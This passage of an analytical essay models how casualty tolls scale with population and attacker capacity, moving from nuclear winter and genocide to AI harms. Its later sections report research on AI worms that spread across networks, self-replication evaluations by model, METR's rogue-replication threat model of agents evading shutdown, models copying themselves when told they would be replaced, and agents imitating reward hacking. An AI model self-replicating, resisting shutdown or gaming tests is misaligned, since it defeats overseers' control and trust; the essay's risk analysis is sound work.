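For hunger, b equals 1 only if the food supply grows along with the population. If the harvest stays the same, a larger population has less food per person. In the smallest war in the table, there is enough food for 6,445 million people. If the world had 10 percent more people and no more food, the number without food would rise from 255 million to 925 million, and b would be about 13.5. In the largest war, the same change would raise the number from 5.3 to 6.0 billion, and b would be about 1.2. World harvests have grown with population, which suggests that b is near 1. But a forecaster who multiplies an old famine estimate by population growth should check that harvests kept up.

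The two kinds of death in a nuclear war also occur in different populations, so in the sum over causes, N has to be the population of the targeted cities for blast and fire, and the world population for famine.

### The dispute over nuclear winter

Whether these famines would happen depends on how much soot the fires send up and how high it rises. Rain washes soot out of the lower atmosphere within weeks, but soot in the stratosphere can stay for years. Toon and colleagues argued in 2006 that 50 to 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs on city centres could disturb the climate more than anything in recorded history. They found that such bombs can produce 100 times as much smoke per kiloton as high-yield weapons, so explosive power is no better a measure of capacity for famine deaths than for direct deaths.

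Ross (2025) reports in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that researchers broadly agree that large amounts of soot in the stratosphere would cool the planet, but have long disagreed about whether burning cities would put that much there. Scientists at universities and civilian agencies mostly think this could happen, while scientists at the Livermore and Los Alamos laboratories, which design American nuclear weapons, doubt that severe cooling is likely. Ross suspects that the laboratories' interest in nuclear weapons has shaped their judgment. That may be true, and it is a reason to want independent checks, but it doesn't show how high smoke would rise.

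The historical evidence doesn't settle the question either. Bomber crews rarely managed to start firestorms, which seems to favour the sceptics, but a nuclear weapon can ignite a large area in an instant. As Wellerstein points out, Hiroshima had a firestorm after the atomic bombing and Nagasaki did not, and two cases are too few to estimate how often a nuclear attack causes one. The National Academies also warn that old urban fires may be poor guides, because building materials and fire safety have changed.

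The National Academies committee ran no models of its own and did not estimate deaths. It found that uncertainty builds up at every step from the explosions to the effects on society, and concluded that it is greatest at the two ends, the fires and the human response, which matter most here. Its largest scenario for future research has 2,000 warheads, fewer than half of the 4,400 in the last row of the table. The committee also thought a country at war would be more likely to use about half of its arsenal than all of it.

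How people respond could change the death toll by billions. In the 2022 estimates, 47 million tonnes of soot would leave 2.5 billion people without food. In the same models, there is enough food for everybody if people waste none of it, eat all the crops that would have fed livestock, and share the food evenly across the world. No government has organised anything like that, so zero deaths is a lower limit rather than a forecast. A United Nations panel is due to publish its own study in 2027.

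All of this affects the size of the exposure and the share of people who survive it. It doesn't change the reason to expect b to be near 1 or above, which is that everyone shares the same atmosphere.

### Harm that stops when the perpetrator's aim is met

A nuclear war could starve people whom neither side wanted to harm. In a genocide, the perpetrators choose whom to kill, and they may stop with weapons and potential victims left over. The intended toll is the number of people in the targeted group. Capacity decides how much of that aim they carry out, so

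toll = the smaller of the aim and the number the perpetrators are able to kill

Suppose a regime sets out to kill everyone in a minority of 100,000 people and has the capacity to kill 300,000. Doubling the minority would double the toll, so b = 1 when N is the size of the minority, but doubling the rest of the country would leave the toll unchanged. More soldiers would not raise the toll either, so c = 0. If the regime could kill only 50,000, the toll would instead depend on its capacity, with b = 0 and c = 1, as in an air raid.

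Real perpetrators have usually fallen somewhere between these cases. In Rwanda in 1994, Hutu extremists killed at least half a million Tutsi, about three quarters of those in the country, within roughly 100 days. The killing ended before the extremists had achieved their aim, because a rebel army, the Rwandan Patriotic Front, defeated the government and left them unable to continue.

The capacity to kill can also differ greatly between places where the aim is the same. Before the Holocaust, the Netherlands had about 140,000 Jews and Denmark fewer than 8,000. Germany and its collaborators killed about 75 percent of the Dutch Jews. In Denmark, most Jews escaped by boat to neutral Sweden, and fewer than 2 percent died. The Netherlands had roughly 18 times as many Jews as Denmark but several hundred times as many deaths. The number of Jews in each country capped the toll, but German control and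 the chances of escape explain most of the difference.

Per-capita rescaling gives badly wrong results for this kind of harm. The Holocaust killed about six million Jews, and the world's population has grown about 3.5-fold since the Second World War, so rescaling the toll by world population gives 21 million. Only about 16 million Jews are alive today, slightly fewer than in 1939. For a group that has not grown, b = 1 implies no increase in the toll.

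Perpetrators don't always aim to kill a whole group. An assassin who wants to kill one politician has the same aim whatever the size of the country, so b and c are both 0. The American planners who wanted to be able to kill a fixed share of the Soviet population had an aim that grew with that population, and they could buy more warheads to match it. The result can look like b = 1, as it can with armies that grow along with their country. Aims can also widen once the killing has begun, as when the Rwandan extremists murdered Hutu who opposed them. Any forecast of deaths from an AI takeover would have to account for the same uncertainty about what the perpetrator wants.

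The table gives the exponents for each pattern on its own. In a catastrophe with several causes of death, different rows apply to different causes.

| Pattern | What limits the toll | b | c | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-propagating | Too few people left to infect | About 1 if R0 is well above 1; 0 if it is well below 1 | About 0 if R0 is well above 1; 1 if it is well below 1 | Influenza in 1918 |
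| Capacity-limited | The attacker's weapons, soldiers or supplies | 0 if extra people live outside the area attacked; 1 at saturation | 1, falling to 0 at saturation | An air raid without a firestorm |
| Common-exposure | The number of people exposed and the strength of the exposure | 1; higher if people share a fixed supply | Depends on how risk rises with exposure; about 0.9 for soot and famine | Famine in a nuclear winter |
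| Limited by the perpetrator's aim | The number of people the perpetrator wants to kill | 1 for the size of a targeted group; 0 for a fixed number of victims | 0 if capacity is sufficient; up to 1 if it is not | Genocide |

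## AI harm limited by computing power

Computing power, or *compute*, can limit the harm an AI system does, just as the supply of bombs limits a bomber crew and the number of people willing to kill limits a genocidal regime. If a shortage of compute stops a system from writing more fraudulent messages or finding more weaknesses in a hospital's software, its harm is capacity-limited, and a larger target population doesn't raise the toll (b = 0). But the supply of compute is growing much faster than the world's population, so a forecast based on past harm could soon be far too low.

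The argument for rescaling past tolls by compute has four steps:

1. Every harmful act by an AI system uses some compute.
2. The number of copies of the system that can run at once equals the available compute divided by the compute that each copy needs.
3. Compute, and the efficiency with which software uses it, are growing far faster than population.
4. Forecasters should therefore adjust past tolls for growth in capacity and not for growth in population.

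*How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, applies similar reasoning to economic growth. Companies can double their stock of AI chips in a year, much faster than the human workforce can grow, so the economy could grow many times faster than it does now if AI could fully replace human workers.

The conclusion about tolls also assumes that more compute means more victims. Harm can require compute without being limited by its supply. Sending letter bombs requires stamps, for example, but doubling the supply of stamps would not double the number of letter bombs. The argument works only if the exponent c is well above 0 when K is measured in compute.

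### How many copies could run

In a 2022 blog post, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky estimated that whoever built the first human-level AI could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each. He assumed that training the system would take 10^30 operations and that running one copy would take 10^14 operations a second. The computing used for training could then run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or a little over 300 million years. The estimate was a guess about a system that might exist around 2036.

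Epoch AI's estimate, from late 2025, is for computers that already existed. It divides the roughly 19 trillion tokens that OpenAI's models were producing each day by the number of tokens that equal one person's working day. A token is a piece of text about three quarters of a word long. The result depends heavily on how many tokens are counted as a working day. At the speed of human thought, a working day is about 240,000 tokens, which gives 80 million digital workers. But on software tasks that take a person an hour, OpenAI's GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens, which gives 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch AI settled on 7 million, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. Dividing OpenAI's computing power by that of a human brain instead gives only about 100,000.

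A cruder calculation gives a similar result. In *Compute as People*, caseymilkweed writes that an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, takes half an hour to do about an hour of expert work on tasks AI can already handle. At that rate, a chip running day and night would do the work of six people on eight-hour shifts. Epoch AI's 7 million workers ran on the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s, or about 15 workers per chip.

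The world's stock of AI chips was equivalent to about 20 million H100s at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). At 6 to 15 workers per chip, that would be 120 to 300 million digital workers, compared with about a billion human knowledge workers. The true number of digital workers was much lower, because some chips were not yet running and many others were being used to train models or select advertisements.

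A digital worker is also less capable than a full employee. *Our latest work* reports that Epoch AI tested six leading models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for an employee. This matters less for harm than for the economy, because a fraudster only needs software that can keep up a convincing conversation.

Who controls the chips matters more. In a war between two countries, K is the attacker's capacity, and here it is the computing power available to the attacker. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, and Anthropic 1.2 million. If one of those companies' own systems caused harm, K might be a large part of that company's computing power. A criminal gang has only the chips it can rent, unless its software can take over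 other people's machines. It can still get good software, since Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the best freely downloadable model only 6 to 7 months behind the best closed ones at cyber tasks.

### How fast compute is growing

The world's population grows by a little under 1 percent a year. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), so it doubles every nine months. The total stock of AI computing power roughly tripled in 2025. The capacity to run agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, grew 4.6-fold in a year, which Epoch AI compares with 2.6-fold for computing power as usually measured.

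Software is becoming more efficient too. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. An attack that today's models can carry out will therefore soon cost very little. The number of copies of the best model grows more slowly, because developers spend much of the saving on models that need more compute.

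Because these growth rates differ so much, even a tiny capacity exponent would matter. If compute tripled every year for ten years, it would grow 59,000-fold, while the population would grow by about 9 percent. With c = 1, the toll would also grow 59,000-fold, up to the limit set by the population. With c = 0.1, it would still triple. Even if b were 1, compute growth would increase the toll more than population growth would, as long as c was above about 0.008.

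Compute can't keep tripling for long without enormous changes to the economy. Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching a trillion dollars a year, almost 1 percent of world economic output. Epoch AI calculates that if the leading companies used most of the world's AI compute and still wanted to quadruple their share of it in absolute terms every year, spending would have to more than double annually. Growth in new capacity has slowed from about 6-fold in 2023, and Epoch AI finds some evidence of a further slowdown, though it is not statistically significant.

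Even a slowdown would not make per-capita rescaling valid, however. AI chips deliver 49 percent more performance per dollar each year. If that continued while spending stayed flat, the chips sold in a year would have about 54 times as much computing power after a decade. The claim about growth is therefore solid, but the link from computing power to victims is much less so, and it seems to differ for persuasion, hacking and weapons.

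### Persuasion

A chatbot that argues with people needs almost nothing except computing power, so it is a favourable case for the argument. Persuasion could cause deaths indirectly, by leading people to refuse a vaccine or join an attack. The first step is to estimate how many people the chatbot could reach.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and human experts try to change strangers' views on British policy issues. AI moved opinion by about 14 percentage points, compared with 8 for elite debaters (including four world champions) and 7 for professional canvassers. In a separate experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as canvassers at raising real-money donations to Save the Children.

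AI's advantage came from the amount it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The restricted AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation and the unrestricted one about 37. Tripling the number of claims raised the persuasive effect from about 9.7 points to 13.8, which corresponds to an exponent of roughly 0.3. Extra compute makes a conversation more persuasive, but with steeply diminishing returns.

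OpenAI would not need extra compute to hold conversations like those in the experiment with billions of people. A typical one had six AI replies, or about 2,400 tokens. At 19 trillion tokens a day, OpenAI's computers could have produced the text for almost eight billion such conversations daily in 2025, nearly one for every person on Earth. This estimate leaves out the compute a model spends on reading and hidden reasoning, but even if each conversation took a hundred times as many tokens, OpenAI could have reached everybody in under four months.

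Most people would not sit down for a 14-minute argument with a chatbot about policy, and a chatbot can't force them to. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested covert persuasion instead. The study gave some of its 3,160 participants a chatbot that secretly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Over eight weeks, this moved opinion by 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points.

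A message has an effect only if someone receives and accepts it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, included both steps when they compared the cost of persuading voters by chatbot and by ordinary campaigning. Experiments that pay people to talk to an AI mainly measure acceptance. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, points out that every campaign and intelligence agency now has access to this technology, but finds no evidence that it is working outside experiments. Covert campaigns try to stay hidden, so the lack of known cases is weaker evidence than it seems, though it is consistent with the result for the covert chatbot.

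The effects also fade. Among people whom Hackenburg and colleagues contacted again after 5 to 10 months, the shift in opinion had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. A campaign could repeat its conversations, but that would take more of people's attention, which was already scarce. For political persuasion, then, c is probably close to 0. Each additional person adds to the attention available, so b is probably close to 1.

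Fraud may be different because some people already answer strangers who promise them love or money, and a human fraudster can talk to only so many of them at a time. Hackenburg and colleagues mention scams among the activities that a shortage of human workers has held back. If they are right, the number of victims could grow almost in proportion to the amount of cheap AI labour, until fraudsters had found most of the people who would respond. The same technology can therefore have different capacity exponents depending on which input was scarce before.

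### Software flaws

AI systems also search software for security flaws, and anyone with enough compute can run many copies at once. The number of flaws found has clearly grown. In *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026), the technology site Clubic reported that the year's count had passed 100,000 by mid-November. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 percent.

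If that steady share holds, the number of exploited flaws has more than doubled along with the number of discoveries, from fewer than 700 out of the total for 2025 to about 1,400 out of 100,000. Compute grew about 2.6-fold over a similar period, which would suggest a capacity exponent of at least 0.7. But the models also became better at finding flaws, and nobody knows what fraction of the world's compute went into the search.

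The number of exploited flaws also doesn't measure the number of victims. Epoch AI, which polled American adults with the firm Ipsos in June and September 2026, reported no detectable increase in the share who had experienced a cyber incident. But three months is a short time, and a poll would miss a small rise. It would probably also miss attacks on companies and hospitals that their customers never heard about.

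Victims might increase more slowly than flaws for three reasons. An intruder needs only one way into a system, so a second flaw in the same program may add little. Attackers also have work to do after they break in, such as collecting ransoms and moving the money. And defenders, who want to repair the flaws they find, do much of the searching. But software maintainers may not be able to keep up with the repairs. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026) reports VulnCheck's count of the flaws in Anthropic's public ledger of AI discoveries. Anthropic had marked 217 as fixed and had reported 4,866 more to maintainers.

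When attackers and defenders both get more compute, the toll depends on which side turns it into results faster. A similar problem arises when two opposing armies grow together. A hundredfold increase in total compute could leave the number of victims unchanged, while a small increase that benefited only attackers could raise that number sharply.

### Autonomous weapons

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that weapons that select and attack people by themselves could become weapons of mass destruction. Rifles are of little use without roughly one soldier each, but these weapons don't need a person to supervise each one, so a small group could launch a very large number of them.

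Russell is right that this removes a real limit. Suppose an army has 10,000 armed drones but only 500 pilots, each of whom can fly one at a time. It can attack with at most 500 drones at once. Software that flies the drones without pilots would let it use all 10,000, a 20-fold increase without adding any weapons.

The increase happens only once. After that, better software may help each drone hit its target, but it can't raise the number in the air to 11,000. Each drone carries its own small processor, so the compute in distant data centres has little effect on how many can fly. The capacity exponent is therefore close to 0 if K means compute and close to 1 if K means drones. Because the drones choose their targets, like the riflemen in Lanchester's model, a larger population would not by itself increase deaths.

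Manufacturing is one remaining limit. According to Ukrainian intelligence, Russia makes 10,000 drones a month, and at that rate a million would take more than eight years. Most of those drones are much larger than a weapon meant to kill one person would have to be, so factories could make small ones far faster. But a million small drones would still need as many motors, batteries and explosive charges as a million large ones. Small drones also have a short range, so somebody would have to bring them close to their victims without being caught.

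Defences make the relationship less regular. As with missiles and interceptors, c can be well above 1 near the point where an attack overwhelms the defence, so a forecaster would get no warning of a large attack from a record of small, failed ones.

### Bottlenecks outside computing

People's limited attention constrains political persuasion before computing power does, and the supply of drones does the same for drone attacks. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan make a similar but more general argument in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in how people and organisations work than on those abilities.

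The objection in the case of harm is that compute is only one of several inputs. An attacker may also need materials, a place to work and other people's cooperation, and the victims will respond. Suppose a group takes nine months to plan an attack and three months to obtain materials and build the weapon, and AI can speed up only the planning. The table shows the effect of increasing the group's compute if planning time falls in proportion.

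| Compute | Planning (months) | Building (months) | Attacks per year | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 3 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0.25 |
| 27 | 0.33 | 3 | 3.6 | 0.10 |
| 81 | 0.11 | 3 | 3.9 | 0.04 |

In this example, c equals the share of the total time that goes into planning. The first tripling of compute doubles the number of attacks. The fourth adds only 7 percent, and no amount of compute can produce more than four attacks a year. After six triplings, c is about 0.004, and growth in population matters more than growth in compute once c falls below 0.008. Forecasting the number of attacks at that point would require knowing how many workshops the group had.

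One reply is that criminals face fewer institutional delays than everyone else. A hospital that wants to use AI has to retrain its staff and satisfy regulators, whereas an attacker needs only one method that works. Evidence that businesses adopt AI slowly is therefore weak evidence that attackers will. I find this persuasive for software attacks, which can be carried out entirely on computers, but not for attacks that require explosives.

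Another reply is that AI may ease these bottlenecks. It could run robots, find a recipe that needs fewer rare materials, or persuade people to do the physical work. Epoch AI notes that 7 million digital workers would far outnumber the roughly 10,000 people at the leading AI companies, so using them for AI research could speed up progress considerably. In the example, halving the building time would raise the ceiling from four attacks a year to eight. But this depends on AI becoming good at long, open-ended work. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a widening gap between its performance on such work and on tasks whose answers a computer can check.

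Slow institutions can also make harm worse. The backlog of unrepaired software flaws, for example, is a bottleneck that helps attackers, and faster repairs would lower the toll at any level of compute. Kapoor and colleagues call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks, and people who worry about fast growth in compute could agree.

The two sides mainly disagree about whether the scarcest input will stay scarce. If it does, a forecaster should include that input in K, just as counting gun barrels would have predicted Russian shellfire better than counting explosives.

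### When capacity exceeds the number of victims

Even if there were no such bottlenecks and compute did limit the harm, rescaling by compute would eventually fail because the number of potential victims is finite. An AI system with enough capacity would run out of people to harm, just as an air force can have more bombs than it needs to destroy a city.

Suppose a campaign can reach one million people a year in a world of eight billion, and its capacity triples every year. After eight years it could reach 6.6 billion people annually, and about two months later its capacity would exceed the world population. The table compares a campaign that never contacts the same person twice with one that contacts people at random. The random campaign reaches a share 1 − exp(−K/N) of the population, the same formula as for bombs that fall at random on a city. The exponents are for the random campaign.

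| Years of growth | Capacity (millions a year) | Share reached, no repeats | Share reached, at random | c | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 81 | 1% | 1% | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 6 | 729 | 9% | 9% | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| 7 | 2,187 | 27% | 24% | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| 8 | 6,561 | 82% | 56% | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 9 | 19,683 | 100% | 91% | 0.23 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 100% | 99.9% | 0.00 | 1.00 |

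For the first six years, the campaign's reach is proportional to compute, and population makes almost no difference. By the tenth year, population limits how many people the campaign can reach. Someone who extrapolated from the early years would predict a reach of 59 billion people a year by the end of the decade, which is more people than exist.

These numbers are not forecasts. The illustration assumes that compute is the only limit, that the campaign keeps a constant share of the world's compute, and that each contact always needs the same amount. It also assumes that the campaign can reach anybody, including people who are offline, and that nobody learns to ignore it. If capacity doubled each year instead of tripling, reaching everyone would take 13 years. If capacity still tripled but started at 1,000 people a year, it would take between 14 and 15 years. With tripling, doubling the world's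 population would add less than eight months to the time needed to reach everyone.

The toll could level off much sooner than the number of people who could be reached. Suppose only one person in a hundred, or 80 million people, would fall for a particular fraud. If the fraudsters could identify these people in advance, compute would stop being the limit after four years instead of eight. N in the formula would then be 80 million, and the toll would grow only if the number of susceptible people grew. If the fraudsters had to contact everybody to find the susceptible ones, compute would remain the limit for another four years.

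## AI harm that spreads: software, agents and pathogens

A fraudster who rents AI chips can contact only as many people as those chips allow. An attacker whose software takes over other people's machines can escape that limit, because each captured machine may supply compute for the next attack. The attacker's capacity then grows with the number of machines captured, so the harm is self-propagating, like an infection. But it spreads among machines, and the number captured does not measure how many people die.

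### When captured machines add capacity

Suppose 100,000 machines are powerful enough to run an AI model and have a weakness an attacker can exploit. The attacker starts with 10 machines, and each takes a week to capture another. If the captured machines sit idle, the attacker gains 10 a week and holds 530 after a year. If the attacker also uses them to capture more, the total doubles every week until few uncaptured machines are left. The table shows how many machines the attacker holds in the second case if nobody repairs any, where c is the exponent for the attacker's starting capacity.

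| Weeks | 10 machines at the start | 20 at the start | 10 at the start, 200,000 vulnerable | c | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 319 | 636 | 320 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 9,290 | 17,000 | 9,740 | 0.87 | 0.07 |
| 15 | 76,600 | 86,800 | 124,000 | 0.18 | 0.70 |
| 20 | 99,100 | 99,500 | 196,000 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

In the fifth week the attack looks capacity-limited, because its reach doubles when the attacker has twice as many machines but barely changes when the vulnerable population doubles. By the twentieth week it looks like an epidemic with a high R0. If defenders always stopped such attacks within a few weeks, the data would therefore give a b near 0, which would be a bad guide to an attack that nobody stopped.

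### An AI worm in a closed network

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to another. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, built one that uses a language model to work out a separate attack for each machine. They released it on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, a mixture of servers, workstations and small connected devices, and left it alone for seven days. They did this 15 times. On average the worm gained full control of 23.1 machines, or 70 percent of the network, and set up working copies of itself on 20.4. (The paper gives 73.8 percent for the first figure, apparently because it divides by the 31.3 weaknesses that the worm identified instead of by 33 machines.)

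Only 44 percent of individual attempts to take control of a machine succeeded. The worm still spread because other copies kept trying the machines where earlier attempts had failed.

The worm's model is free to download and fits on a single AI chip. Captured machines with a suitable chip can run the model, and those without one send their queries to a machine that has one. In the main runs, however, the model ran on a pool of the researchers' own chips, because they didn't have enough to equip every simulated network. They tested the use of victims' chips separately, and it worked in 22 of 32 attempts (68.8 percent). The experiments therefore showed that the worm can spread and that it can run on victims' chips, but they didn't show it doing both together across a network.

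This may be one reason the spread didn't accelerate. The number of captured machines rose at a steady rate and then levelled off, and the worm took about five days to reach half the network. A network of 33 machines also allows only five doublings.

Conditions favoured the worm. The researchers had planted at least one weakness in every machine, every machine could reach every other, and none ran security software. The result is good evidence that a small, free model can keep a worm spreading, but weak evidence about what share of a real network it would infect.

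### What would limit its reach elsewhere

Outside the laboratory, the first constraint on spread is the number of vulnerable machines that can run the model. Guan and colleagues estimate that Nvidia shipped 15 to 20 million data-centre chips in four years, most with enough memory to run it. But Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) say in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* that few of the servers an attacker can reach from the internet have such chips.

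A worm can also capture machines without suitable chips, but they don't add to its capacity. Suppose a machine with a suitable chip can capture 50 others before somebody cleans it up, and one machine in 100 has such a chip. Each machine with a chip then captures an average of 0.5 others with chips, which is equivalent to an R0 of 0.5. An outbreak that starts from one such machine captures about 100 machines in total before dying out, whether the internet has a million vulnerable machines or a billion. If one machine in 25 has a suitable chip, the equivalent R0 is 2, and the worm can keep spreading until targets run short. Smaller models make this more likely because they run on more machines. Air and colleagues tested two that are small enough to run on the best consumer graphics cards.

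How far a worm spreads depends on how machines are connected, as in the example of the islands with and without ferries. Many organisations divide their networks into sections that can't contact each other freely, so a worm that gets into one section can reach only the machines there. Guan and colleagues describe their undivided network as a worst case.

A captured machine keeps attacking until defenders remove the worm's copy from it. If a copy takes a week to capture another machine that can run the model, and defenders remove it after ten days, it produces 1.4 new copies on average and the worm spreads. Removing it after five days lowers the average to 0.7, and a typical outbreak ends after three or four machines. Air and colleagues cite a median detection time of 10 days for companies, while copying took 30 to 60 minutes in their own tests.

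The worm's surviving copies can reinfect a cleaned machine unless someone also fixes the flaw. For older worms, one repair was enough because each worm relied on a short, fixed list of flaws. The AI worm could use different flaws on different machines, including some that became public after its model's training ended. It gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts on three machines with such recent flaws.

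### Have worms grown with the internet?

Past worms allow a rough test of whether digital outbreaks grow as fast as the population of machines they strike. The Morris worm, which a graduate student released in November 1988, is usually estimated to have infected 6,000 machines. Lottor (1992), in *Internet Growth (1981-1991)*, counted 56,000 internet hosts (machines with their own internet address) in October 1988. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) recorded about 75,000 machines infected by the Slammer worm in January 2003. Growth rates in Internet News' *The Ever-Expanding Web* imply that there were about 172 million hosts at that time.

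WannaCry encrypted hundreds of thousands of machines in 2017. The host count closest to that date is 1.01 billion for January 2019, from Statista's *Number of worldwide internet hosts in the domain name system (DNS)* (2019). The table also includes two worms from the early 2000s.

| Worm | Machines infected | Internet hosts | Share of hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris, 1988 | 6,000 | 56,000 | 11% |
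| Code Red, 2001 | 359,000 | 147 million | 0.24% |
| Slammer, 2003 | 75,000 | 172 million | 0.04% |
| Witty, 2004 | 12,000 | 233 million | 0.005% |
| WannaCry, 2017 | Hundreds of thousands | 1,010 million | 0.02–0.1% |

The number of machines that worms reach has grown more slowly than the internet. The number of hosts grew about 18,000-fold between the first row and the last. Scaled up in proportion, the Morris worm would have reached 108 million machines, more than 100 times as many as WannaCry did. A power law through those two worms has an exponent between 0.36 and 0.52.

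That exponent isn't b, because N should count only the machines a worm can infect, not the whole internet. Slammer could infect only machines that ran a particular Microsoft database program without the latest patch, and it reached more than 90 percent of them within 10 minutes. A worm that reaches nearly every vulnerable machine will infect about twice as many if there are twice as many to infect, so b is close to 1 for such a worm. The share of the internet that any one flaw exposes seems to have fallen since 1988, when a few kinds of computer made up much of the network.

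The shares are rough. According to the programmer Paul Graham, who says he was there, the 6,000 figure for the Morris worm came from somebody's guess that it had infected a tenth of about 60,000 machines. If so, the table's 11 percent mostly reflects that guess. The method of counting hosts also changed in 1998, and ISC's *About the Internet Domain Survey* warns against comparing the earlier and later counts directly. The survey covered only the older type of internet address, and ISC later ended it because it had become "increasingly misleading" (*Internet Domain Survey*). The table also includes only famous worms, so it leaves out those that failed to spread.

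Even with better counts, past worms would be a poor guide to one that isn't limited to a single flaw. Such a worm could infect machines with many different weaknesses, so N could be a much larger share of the internet than it was for Slammer, even if the internet stopped growing.

It would probably spread much more slowly, though. Slammer was 376 bytes long and tried internet addresses at random, about 4,000 a second from each infected machine. With 75,000 vulnerable machines among 4.3 billion possible addresses, each copy would have reached a new vulnerable machine every 14 seconds, and the number of copies would have doubled every 10 seconds. Twice as many vulnerable machines would have halved those times, so early transmission was density-dependent. Growth slowed after about three minutes because the copies were competing for the same internet connections. Even so, nearly every vulnerable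 machine had the worm by the time people began to block the traffic.

The AI worm must query its model hundreds of times for each target, so extra vulnerable machines nearby would speed it up much less. Defenders therefore have days instead of minutes to respond, although faster chips and more efficient models will shorten that time.

### Copies that buy or steal their own compute

In 2024 METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, described a danger it called rogue replication, in which AI agents acquire resources and avoid being shut down. These agents could steal compute, as a computer worm does, or rent it with money they had earned or stolen.

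Renting would also create a threshold. Air and colleagues put the price of a chip that can run their smaller models at $1 to $2 an hour. At $2, a copy costs about $1,440 a month. If each copy earns $2,160 a month, the surplus pays for half of another copy, and the number of copies grows by half every month, or about 130-fold in a year. If each copy earns less than $1,440, the copies die out once their savings are gone. As copies multiply, they would compete for the same customers or fraud victims, so income per copy would fall and growth would eventually stop. Money sets the limit in this case, and a larger human population would raise it only by providing more customers or victims.

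AI companies used to give autonomous replication more weight in their safety policies. Anthropic's policy originally listed it as a trigger for stricter safeguards, but the 2026 version does not. OpenAI moved it into a research category that doesn't delay model releases. Meanwhile, Air and colleagues report that success rates in the UK AI Security Institute's self-replication evaluations rose from 5 percent to 60 percent between 2023 and 2025. In RepliBench, a 2025 set of tests that scores each step of replication separately, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded more than half the time on 15 of 20 groups of tasks when given ten tries.

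Air and colleagues tested the whole process at once. A model had to break into a machine and install a working AI model there, along with the software it needs to act as an agent. The table excludes runs in which the model refused. The last column shows how many machines each copy would have to attack before its removal to produce one new copy on average, equivalent to R0 = 1.

| Model | Successful runs | Success rate | Attacks needed per copy |
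|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 2 of 36 | 6% | 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 6 of 37 | 16% | 6.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 29 of 36 | 81% | 1.2 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0 of 47 | 0% | – |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 12 of 36 | 33% | 3 |
| Qwen3.6-27B (free to download) | 16 of 48 | 33% | 3 |

A moderate improvement can therefore take a model across the threshold, if the model can find several suitable machines before anyone removes it. These tests predate the current leading models, so today's rates are probably higher. But the Claude and GPT models installed a copy of a free Qwen model instead of themselves, because their own files stay on their developers' computers. To copy itself, a rogue version of one of them would first have to get those files out.

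In one demonstration, a free Qwen model was given a single instruction and spread from a rented machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Long chains were rare in the controlled tests, however. Another Qwen model succeeded 19 percent of the time on the first machine, 9 percent on the second and 6 percent on the third. If each copy had only one try, about one chain in 1,000 would complete all three steps.

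The researchers told each agent which machine to attack. That machine had one simple weakness, no defences and a suitable chip. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is finding servers that have such chips and that an agent can reach and break into. The last column of the table assumes that an agent has already found such servers.

It is unclear whether a model would try to spread on its own. The UK institute saw no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, but in other experiments models tried to copy themselves under particular pressures, such as being told that their developers would replace them. Even if models never tried to spread on their own, a person could still launch a worm on purpose.

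### Behaviour that spreads between agents

AI agents can also spread harm without taking over any machines, if they copy what other agents do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents received programming problems with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. An agent could report the fault, submit a correct program that failed the test, or cheat by writing code designed only to pass it, which the instructions forbade. Seven percent of agents cheated when they worked alone, but 94 percent did when they could see a teammate's cheat that the automated check had accepted.

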